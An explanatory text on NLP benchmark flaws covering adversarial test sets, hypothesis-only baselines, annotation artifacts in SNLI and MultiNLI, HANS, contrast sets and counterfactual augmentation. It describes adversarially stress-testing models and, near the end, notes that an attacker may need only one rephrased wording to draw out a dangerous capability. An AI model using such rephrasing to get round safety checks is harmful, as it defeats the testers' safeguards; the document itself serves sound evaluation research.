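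This has happened in experiments. RoBERTa does better than BERT on the questions written against BiDAF and BERT, and slightly worse on those written against RoBERTa. In Adversarial NLI, the RoBERTa models that workers attacked in the second round scored 19.3% on the resulting test. A BERT model that had also trained on the first round's examples scored 32.6%, although RoBERTa did better on SNLI. Even changing the random seed can change the score substantially. The copy of RoBERTa that workers attacked in Beat the AI scored 5.9 on the test set written against it, while new copies, trained on the same data in a different order and from different starting values, averaged 26.7.

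AddAny had the same weakness, but more severely. Word strings tailored to one system lowered that system's F1 to between 3 and 12, but the other three systems mostly scored between 45 and 61 on the same strings. The average of 6.7 therefore shows how far a determined search can lower a particular system's score. AddSent's sentences lowered other systems' scores nearly as much as the original target's, so its result is much better evidence of a failing the systems share.

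Bowman and Dahl also object that an adversarial set leaves out whatever the target model already does well. If a newer model had lost one of those skills, the test might not reveal it. They would rather repair ordinary benchmarks with broader coverage, more careful labels and many more items, though they estimate that half a million inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

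Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend the approach in *Dynabench*, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average for a system in a critical role. Their team included Nie, Jia and others who had built adversarial sets, and Dynabench was a public platform for making more of them. They accept that a set can depend too heavily on the model it was built to fool, and propose attacking a group of models with different designs. They would also test each new model on every earlier round and on good fixed tests, to check that it had not lost older skills. They concede that they cannot allow for models that do not exist yet ("Obviously, we can't"), but hope that a varied group of current models is a close enough stand-in.

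Adversarial NLI gives that hope some support. Its workers tried to fool RoBERTa but never XLNet, a model with a different design. After the same training, XLNet scored 55.1% across the three rounds and RoBERTa scored 53.7%. If the items had exploited only weaknesses specific to RoBERTa, XLNet should have done far better. The difficulty was largely common to the models of the time, although the ranking among them was unreliable.

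Measuring how much effort it takes to find a mistake avoids part of the selection problem. Bowman and Dahl themselves see a place for adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and compare how hard it is to make each one fail. No system is then tested on questions made from another system's failures. The error rates and numbers of tries that Nie and colleagues recorded are an early version of this measure, though they also depend on the passages and on how skilled and well paid the attackers are.

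Writing test items to fool a model did not remove every shortcut either. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on the hypotheses without the passages. It scored 46.3% in the second round and 42.8% in the third, within three points of the version trained on both.

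## Answering an inference test without the first sentence

On a fair inference test, a model that never sees the premise should do no better than guessing, because nobody can tell whether "Bad weather delayed a boat" follows from a sentence they have not read. In 2018, two groups of researchers showed that models given only the hypotheses from SNLI picked the right label about two thirds of the time. Nie and colleagues' hypothesis-only model later beat guessing on their adversarial set too. The score of such a model is called a hypothesis-only baseline, and it is the inference-test counterpart of Kaushik and Lipton's partial-input baselines for reading tests.

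### How workers wrote the sentences

Bowman and colleagues gave SNLI's workers an example to follow. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the definitely true sentence was "There are animals outdoors," the possibly true one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch." A help page told workers not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, which a few had been doing.

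Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure to build a more varied dataset, MultiNLI. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government reports. A group of 387 workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of the genres. The "mismatched" test set covers the other five, to check how well models handle unfamiliar text. But only the source of the premises changes in the mismatched set, because workers from the same group wrote its hypotheses with much the same instructions.

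A worker who has to write hundreds of these will look for a formula. Saying that the person in the photograph is asleep contradicts almost any caption about an activity, and so does saying that nobody is there.

### Words that give away the label

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for traces of such formulas. Bowman, who had helped create both datasets, was one of the authors. They called the traces annotation artifacts, meaning patterns left in the data by the way people wrote the items. These are typical of SNLI:

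| Label | Telltale words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, (at) least | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | Add a detail that the caption leaves out |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the scene or describe an incompatible one |

"Cat" is on the list probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral sentences also tend to add a cause or a purpose. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. In the instructions' example about the two dogs, the true sentence uses "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

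Adding a detail makes a sentence longer, so length is a clue too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word comes from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

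The simplest way to measure how strongly a word signals a label is to count how often they appear together. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) does this for a sample of 133,629 SNLI pairs. "Sleeping" appears in 1,747 of the hypotheses, and 84% of those are contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of all pairs, so a hypothesis containing "sleeping" is about 2.5 times as likely as average to be one.

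Gururangan and colleagues used the logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

For "sleeping", the PMI is log(0.84/0.33), or 0.92 with natural logarithms. The raw measure overrates rare words. A word that occurred only ten times, always in contradictions, would have a PMI of log 3, or 1.10, although it would rarely be useful. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. The rare word then has 110 contradictions out of 310 appearances, and its PMI falls to 0.06, while the PMI of "sleeping" falls only to 0.83.

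Even "sleeping" does not help much alone. It appears in 1.3% of the hypotheses, so someone who answered "contradiction" whenever they saw it, and guessed otherwise, would raise their score by about 0.7 percentage points. Proebsting and Poliak found that a simple classifier given only SNLI's ten most informative words did barely better than always choosing the most common label, but scored 64% when given all the words. A high hypothesis-only score on SNLI therefore depends on many small clues, so it is hard to clean up the dataset by deleting a few words.

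### How far the clues go

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses and their labels. FastText ignores grammar and treats a sentence as a collection of single words and neighboring pairs. These are its accuracies, in percent:

| | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
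| FastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

MultiNLI's wider range of premises seems to have weakened the clues without removing them. Testing on new genres made almost no further difference, as we would expect if the clues come from the people who wrote the hypotheses.

Williams and colleagues had already noticed one of these clues when they published MultiNLI. In its development set, 48% of the pairs containing a negation were contradictions. Their models were slightly more accurate on those pairs than on the rest, and the researchers suggested that the models might be using negation as a sign of contradiction.

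*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), published the same month as Gururangan and colleagues' study, tested a neural network on ten inference datasets. People wrote the hypotheses for two of them, SNLI and MultiNLI. For five others, researchers paired or generated the sentences mostly by program, and people only chose the labels. For the last three, a program converted data from other language tasks into inference pairs. The scores are test-set accuracies, except for MultiNLI, where they come from the matched development set.

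| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Sentence pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by people | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | Written by people | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| JOCI | Labeled by people | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | Labeled by people | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | Labeled by people | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Labeled by people | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
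| ADD-1 | Labeled by people | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SPR | Converted by program | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Converted by program | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | Converted by program | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets. On the other four it got exactly the same score, because it had learned to give that label every time. The gain was by far the largest on SNLI, which fits the idea that asking people to invent sentences creates clues. But the gain was slightly larger on SPR, where nobody wrote the hypotheses, than on MultiNLI, where people did, and Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction.

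Dataset size separates the wins from the ties better than method does. All four ties are on datasets with 10,000 pairs or fewer, and all six wins are on datasets with at least 25,000. The small datasets may contain fewer clues, or the network may have had too few examples to learn them.

The converted datasets contain a different kind of clue. The program that made FN+ swapped single words in existing sentences and sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues read 50 sentences the network had correctly labeled "entailed" and 50 it had correctly labeled "not entailed". They found that 88% of the entailed sentences were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others, so the network had probably learned to label ungrammatical sentences "not entailed".

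On SPR the network did better than the best published system that saw both sentences, which had scored 80.6. Many SPR hypotheses state that something in the premise had a certain property, such as being sentient. A reader needs only general knowledge to accept this of "experts" and reject it of "the campaign". Poliak and colleagues point out that it isn't wrong to use such knowledge to understand language, but questions that can be answered with it alone don't test inference from a premise.

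Hiring experts to write the sentences does not solve the problem. Physicians wrote MedNLI, a dataset based on patient notes, using SNLI's procedure. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 61.9 without the premises, between its scores on MultiNLI and SNLI. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) later confirmed that the physicians' sentences contained artifacts. Specialists also write many of the questions in tests of hazardous biology. The equivalent check for those tests is to show a model the answer options without the question.

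Language models wrote more formulaic sentences than crowd workers did. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A hypothesis-only version of BERT got 72% on the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences. About a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain the word "swimming", usually in the phrase "swimming in a pool". Newer models may vary their wording more, but a test maker who uses one to write items has good reason to run the same hypothesis-only check.

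### What a low score leaves open

Poliak and colleagues urged researchers to report a hypothesis-only baseline for every new inference dataset, and many now do. A high score is a clear warning of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a low score does not rule them out.

They built a version of SNLI with a trivial shortcut that no partial-input baseline could find. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination gave the label:

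| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so the code word in either half of an item doesn't reveal the label by itself. A model that sees both halves can memorize the nine combinations and get every item right without understanding any English.

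They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, recovering 15% of the items it had missed. For one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model now correctly answered "contradiction", presumably because children facing a camera in the training captions are usually smiling. That is reasonable knowledge about photographs, so the gain may not come entirely from flaws in the data, but the model still had no information about what this boy was doing.

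Matching words between question and passage, which Jia and Liang exploited on SQuAD, is a shortcut of the same type. It needs both texts, so it stops working when either one is hidden. The low scores that Kaushik and Lipton reported for SQuAD with the question or passage removed were therefore compatible with heavy use of this shortcut.

A low score can also mean that the researchers used a weak model. In DPR, a typical premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs" or "people". A person can usually tell which version is right without seeing the premise, because the hypothesis repeats nearly all of it. Poliak and colleagues expected this to favor a hypothesis-only model, but their network, trained on 3,400 examples, did not learn to use that information and scored exactly 50%. On MultiNLI, fastText reached 53.9% from the hypothesis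 alone, while a larger pretrained model reached 61.7% in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023). A hypothesis-only score is best read as a lower limit on the accuracy a model can reach using only the hypotheses.

Some dataset makers still draw stronger conclusions from the check than it can support. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply without the premises and concludes that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. But the models had trained on a different scientific dataset, so the check could detect only artifacts that the two datasets share.

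### What a high score says about a full model

Gururangan and colleagues also wanted to know whether the leading inference models, which see both sentences, were using these clues. They divided each test set in two. The items that fastText labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone were "easy", and the ones it got wrong were "hard". They then trained three leading models in the normal way and scored them on each part:

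| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Every model did at least 20 points worse on the hard items than on the easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated the models' success. They added that most of the models' correct answers were on easy items, but that would be true of almost any model on SNLI, since two thirds of its items are easy.

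A hypothesis-only classifier can score 67% when only half of the items contain a clue. Suppose that in a test of 100 items, 50 hypotheses contain a decisive clue and 50 contain none. The classifier gets the first 50 right and, by guessing, about 17 of the rest, for a total of 67. The figure therefore does not mean that 67% of a full model's score came from the shortcut.

Suppose two full models each average 86.5 correct answers on this test. Model A follows the clue whenever there is one, which gives it 50 correct answers. It compares the sentences only in the other 50 items, where it is right 73% of the time and gets another 36.5. Model B ignores the clues, compares the sentences in every item and is right 86.5% of the time. Although the two scores are the same, the shortcut supplied 58% of A's correct answers and none of B's.

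Splitting the test into easy and hard items helps distinguish model A from model B. The hard items are the 33 that the classifier misses, and none of them has a clue. A would score 73% on the hard items and 93% on the easy ones, while B would score 86.5% on both. DIIN's SNLI scores, 72.7% on hard items and 93.4% on easy ones, are almost exactly what A would get, and the same calculation also fits the other two models. On MultiNLI, the calculation gives easy scores that are three to four points too low, so the close fit on SNLI may be partly luck.

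Yet a model that never used the clues could show the same gap if the items with clues were also easier to judge by reading both sentences. "There are animals outdoors" is so general that it is easy to guess, but also easy to check against a caption about dogs in a field. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledged that easy items test real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. They gave no human scores for the two parts, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap comes from difficulty.

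The hard scores are also evidence in the models' favor. The hard items are the ones fastText gets wrong, so a model that answered exactly as fastText does would score zero on them. DIIN scored 72.7%. Clues in the hypotheses that are too subtle for fastText could account for a little of that, but most of it must have come from using the premise.

Keeping only the hard items does not give researchers a clean test either. If they removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mainly in entailed and neutral sentences, and a model could learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues thought balancing the clues across the labels was better than trying to eliminate them.

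A hypothesis-only baseline comes from a separate model trained without the premises. Elazar and colleagues stress that it therefore measures what is in the data, not what a full model does with it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A student who never sees the context has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines AI judges that look for errors in the records of other AI systems, also interprets these baselines as showing that a clue exists, and says that finding out whether a model uses it takes a different experiment. Srikanth and Rudinger ran such an experiment by rewriting premises so that the correct label changed, and a model trained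 on SNLI usually changed its answer too.

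## Changing an item slightly to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can find out whether a full model uses a shortcut by writing items on which the shortcut and the skill lead to different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for inference models that are given both sentences. They suspected that the models answered "entailment" whenever a hypothesis reused the words of its premise.

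### The same words with a different meaning

MultiNLI's training data supports that rule. Of the hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise, 2,158 follow from it and only 261 do not. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because about half of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can treat a missing negation as a special case and keep the rule for everything else.

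McCoy and colleagues tested three forms of the rule, each a special case of the one above it. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy after training on MultiNLI:

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis where this is wrong | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
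| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

The sentences come from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 pairs that the researchers generated from 30 templates. The shortcut works in half of the templates, where the premise implies the hypothesis, and fails in the rest. The researchers chose the vocabulary so that lawyers are as likely to visit doctors as doctors are to visit lawyers, so the hypothesis alone doesn't indicate the right label. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so guessing scores 50%.

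BERT's accuracy was 84% on MultiNLI and about 55% on HANS. The HANS average is close to chance, but BERT scored 97% on one half and 12% on the other, while guessing would give about 50% on each. It scored zero on pairs that only swap the subject and the object, like the pair about the doctors and the lawyer.

People found HANS harder than MultiNLI too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded everyone who missed an easy check question, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so the shortcuts probably didn't cause their errors.

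HANS uses artificial sentences to test for specific shortcuts that models are suspected of using. But a benchmark's makers may not know which shortcuts to suspect, and may want to know how a model handles the items they already have.

### Small edits by experts

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets, which experts create by making small edits to ordinary test items that usually change the right answer. The editors were language researchers, usually the people who had made the original dataset and so knew what it was supposed to test. They didn't use a model to guide their edits, because they wanted to avoid building a test around one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes.

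No formula defines a small edit, so the experts used their judgment. For example, in a sentence about an astronaut's career, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. The rest of the sentence stays the same, including any accidental clues in it, so a model cannot use those clues to tell the two versions apart. Contrast sets detect models that keep the same answer when the right answer changes. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences test for the opposite error, since they leave the right answer unchanged.

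Here is how a model can do well on average and still fail such a test. In the lighthouse passage, the light failed in 1911 and the keeper "burned driftwood on the rocks until spring". Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question if all its important words are in the passage, and "no" otherwise:

| Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Did the keeper burn driftwood until spring? | Yes | Yes |
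| Edit 1: Did the keeper burn driftwood until autumn? | No | No |
| Edit 2: Did the keeper burn lamp oil until spring? | No | No |
| Edit 3: Did the keeper burn driftwood until the light failed? | No | Yes |

The model is right on three of the four questions. If every contrast set in a test went like this one, the model's accuracy would be 75%. Gardner and colleagues define consistency as the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, so this model's consistency would be zero. Another model could also reach 75% accuracy by getting three quarters of the sets entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, and its consistency would be 75%.

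The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On four of them, they also tested colleagues who had not written the edits. The scoring rules differ between datasets, so the comparisons that matter are within each row:

| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
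| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | Apply a general passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | not tested | not tested |
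| DROP | Count, sort and calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | not tested | not tested |
| MATRES | Decide which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | not tested | not tested |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | not tested | not tested |
| UD English | Work out which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested | not tested |

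The size of the model's drop varied widely between datasets. On PERSPECTRUM it lost less than five points and stayed within five points of people on the edited items. On Quoref it lost 15, but people lost nearly seven, so some of the edits may have made the questions harder. The human scores came from small samples of little more than 100 items, so chance could account for part of people's drop.

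The cause is clearer in DROP, where the model did worst on edits that broke a known pattern in the data. The original questions about which of two events happened first usually mentioned the events in the order they appeared in the passage. The model scored 47.3 when the editors rearranged events and 67.5 when they added an extra step of reasoning, which ought to be harder.

The result for UD English is the most damning. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Guessing at random between the two words would get both versions right 25% of the time, but the model got both right only 17.3% of the time. It mostly chose the same word in both versions, whatever came after "with". The same type of model scored 95.7 on a standard benchmark for analyzing sentence structure.

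Consistency also depends on how many items a set contains. A model that gets 90% of items right, with independent mistakes, will be consistent on 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five. BoolQ's sets average nearly six items each, so a consistency of 59% there is better than the same score on pairs. A model with that score on BoolQ must have made most of its mistakes in a minority of the sets.

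A good score on contrast sets is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues concede that a bad score can show that a model lacks the intended skill near a test item, but a good score cannot confirm that the model has the skill, because no editor can try every variation.

### Training on the edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited items for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. In one review, "3 stars out of 10" became "8 stars out of 10". Training data that includes both the originals and the rewritten copies is called counterfactually augmented data.

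The researchers trained BERT and a much simpler classifier, which weighs individual words, on about 1,700 original reviews, the same number of edited ones, or both:

| Training reviews | Word classifier, original | Word classifier, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

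Trained only on the original reviews, the word classifier treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Someone who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one leaves the word "horror" in, so it appears about equally often with each label in the combined original and edited reviews and no longer helps predict the label. BERT lost only five points on the edited reviews, perhaps because its earlier training on general text had already included many contexts where such clues fail.

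BERT did much worse on inference. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite SNLI premises to fit each of the other two labels, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on the rewritten ones. A model given only the hypotheses fell from 69.0% to 15.4%. Because its input didn't change, it had to give both rewritten pairs the same answer as the original. It was therefore wrong on both rewrites of the 69% of items it had originally got right, and right on one of the two rewrites of the other 31%, for an expected accuracy of 15.5%. BERT's 54.3% is far above this, so it was using the premise on many items, though much less reliably than its original score implied.

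It is less clear whether the edits make better training data. BERT trained on both original and edited film reviews was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited film reviews. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no such advantage for inference, and models trained on the edits were sometimes less robust. It still recommends expert edits for finding gaps in a test.

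### Which clues count as flaws

The word "horror" clearly shouldn't decide whether a review is favorable. "Amazing" is a harder case because people mostly use it to praise things, but *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is just as suspect in a test of understanding. Reviewers also write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically, and a competent reader takes this into account. Relying on the word alone is fine for sorting reviews, but success at that depends more on how often reviewers use the word than on whether the machine can read.

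They generalize this into a demanding standard for what they call competency problems, in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, should by itself give any information about the label. Any correlation between a word and a label then counts as an artifact.

Their test for such artifacts works like checking a die for bias. Each label covers a third of SNLI, so an uninformative word should appear with each label about a third of the time. If a word appears *n* times and a share *p* of those appearances have a given label, the test computes

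*z* = (*p* − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / *n*)

which is the distance from one third, measured in units of the variation to expect from chance. Because the researchers tested 28,000 words, some of which would look unusual by luck, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5.

"Sleeping" appears 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, which gives it a *z* of about 45. A word that appears ten times, always in contradictions, gets 4.5 and narrowly misses the threshold. A common word that appears 100,000 times, 35% of them in one label, gets 11 and passes easily, although pointwise mutual information would rank it near the bottom. In SNLI, the test flagged words as ordinary as "for", "to" and "there". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues also showed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the most strongly flagged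 words than for the most weakly flagged. They acknowledge that a single word is a strange input for an inference model, so this may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

The test is better at detecting whether a clue exists than at measuring how much it matters. With enough data, even a 34% share would pass the threshold, though following that clue would barely improve anyone's score.

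Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard is almost impossible to meet. Even in a toy language for restaurant reviews, the labels are independent of every word only if negated and plain sentences are exactly equally common within each label. He proposes separating clues by whether editing them changes the correct label. If a review says "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the opinion the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Both words predict praise in a collection whose reviewers like pizza, but "pizza" will stop predicting it when the reviewers have different tastes. Telling the two kinds of clue apart takes knowledge of the task, which word counts cannot supply. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) raises a related worry, that balancing a dataset too thoroughly removes meaningful information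 along with the accidental clues.

Eisenstein's narrower definition is more useful for interpreting a score, because it picks out the clues most likely to stop working elsewhere. *Competency Problems* warns that if every edit changes the label, the edited items carry the old clues in reverse. That is why the word classifier trained on edited film reviews did so badly on the originals. The paper advises changing the label in about half of the edits. Testers should also score the original and edited items together, as the consistency metric does.

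### A missing ability or an unreliable one

BERT may have scored zero on swapped subjects and objects because it had never learned to tell who did what to whom. Or it may have learned this from general text but failed to use it because MultiNLI seldom required it. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between these explanations.

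Researchers added a few training examples in which swapping the subject and object changed the meaning. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not imply that 16 El Grecos contain the collection. If BERT hadn't learned the grammar, a few examples should help little, and only with swaps. If it had learned the grammar but wasn't using it, the examples might lead it to use the grammar in other kinds of sentences too.

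The second prediction mostly held. With 1,215 added examples, or 0.4% of the training set, accuracy on the HANS items where word overlap misleads rose from 28% to 73%. (The 28% is higher than the 16% above because it averages many training runs.) Accuracy on misleading sentences with prepositional phrases, which were not among the added examples, rose from 41% to 89%. MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. BERT lost some accuracy on items where the shortcut works, but the best model did about equally well on both kinds of item. That would not happen if the model had only become more likely to answer "not entailed".

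McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the random order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on items that swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. All had the same general training, so the difference lay in whether they had learned to use word order for this task, which their MultiNLI scores did not reveal.

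There is also evidence that models lack some abilities. In Min and colleagues' experiment, accuracy reached only 13% on misleading passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers". *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) used simulated data and found that counterexamples usually corrected a model's answers on similar items without making it rely on the better clue in general.

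*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) found both patterns in older inference models. One test adds the pointless phrase "and true is true" to each hypothesis. A hundred training examples closed over 90% of one model's gap on that test, but extra examples barely helped with misspelled words. However, closing the gap does not prove that the model had the ability all along. The same model also caught up on a numerical reasoning test after 100 examples, and three simple rules could answer over 80% of that test. Improvement on kinds of items the model has not practiced, as with the prepositional phrases, is much better evidence.

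So BERT mostly had the ability to use word order but didn't use it, while it may not have understood passives. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, so it needs the condition in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that some plausible explanation must account for the failure better than a lack of ability does. Min and colleagues' experiment provides such an explanation for word order.

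In newer models, the same ability can be reliable on short problems and unreliable on long ones. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on pairs of equivalent problems about which things are in front of or behind others. With chains of four, the model got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs. With chains of 1,024, its average accuracy was 73.1%, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%. In that 32.7%, its success depended on how the problem was presented. Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) found models whose accuracy on logic questions hardly moved after the questions were edited, although many of their individual answers changed.

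Someone who uses a system to read contracts needs it to be right on every version of a question, so low consistency is a good reason not to trust it. But an attacker who can rephrase a request and recognize a working answer may need only one wording to work. For a dangerous capability, failure on some wordings is therefore poor evidence of safety, unless testers have also shown that other wordings, more attempts and a little extra training do not help.

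## What happened when later models took the same tests

Most of the failures described so far come from models built between 2016 and 2020. Later models have done much better on nearly all the same tests, though they improved faster on some than others. Recent scores are scarce, partly because developers stopped reporting them. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that among the papers announcing major large language models, only GPT-3's, in 2020, gave a score on an inference benchmark.

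### Misleading sentences

Jia and Liang's added sentences more than halved the average system's F1 in 2017. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compared ReasoNet, the system in their study with the best ordinary SQuAD score, with two later models that had first trained on large amounts of general text. The last row gives Jia and Liang's human scores:

| | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
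|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The gap between systems and people on AddSent shrank from about 40 points to about 10 in two years. Bowman knew of no later scores on the same data, and there seem to be none from 2025 or 2026 either.

The closest substitute is AddSentDiverse, a variant with more varied misleading sentences, introduced in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018). *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports results on it for GPT-3.5, which was given one worked example in the prompt. GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 88.2 on the ordinary test to 70.8 on AddSentDiverse, while that of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT that had trained on SQuAD, fell from 93.7 to 46.4. GPT-3.5 thus did worse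 than DeBERTa on the ordinary test but 24 points better on the altered one. These scores don't extend the table above because AddSentDiverse is a harder test, on which BERT scored only 32.5.

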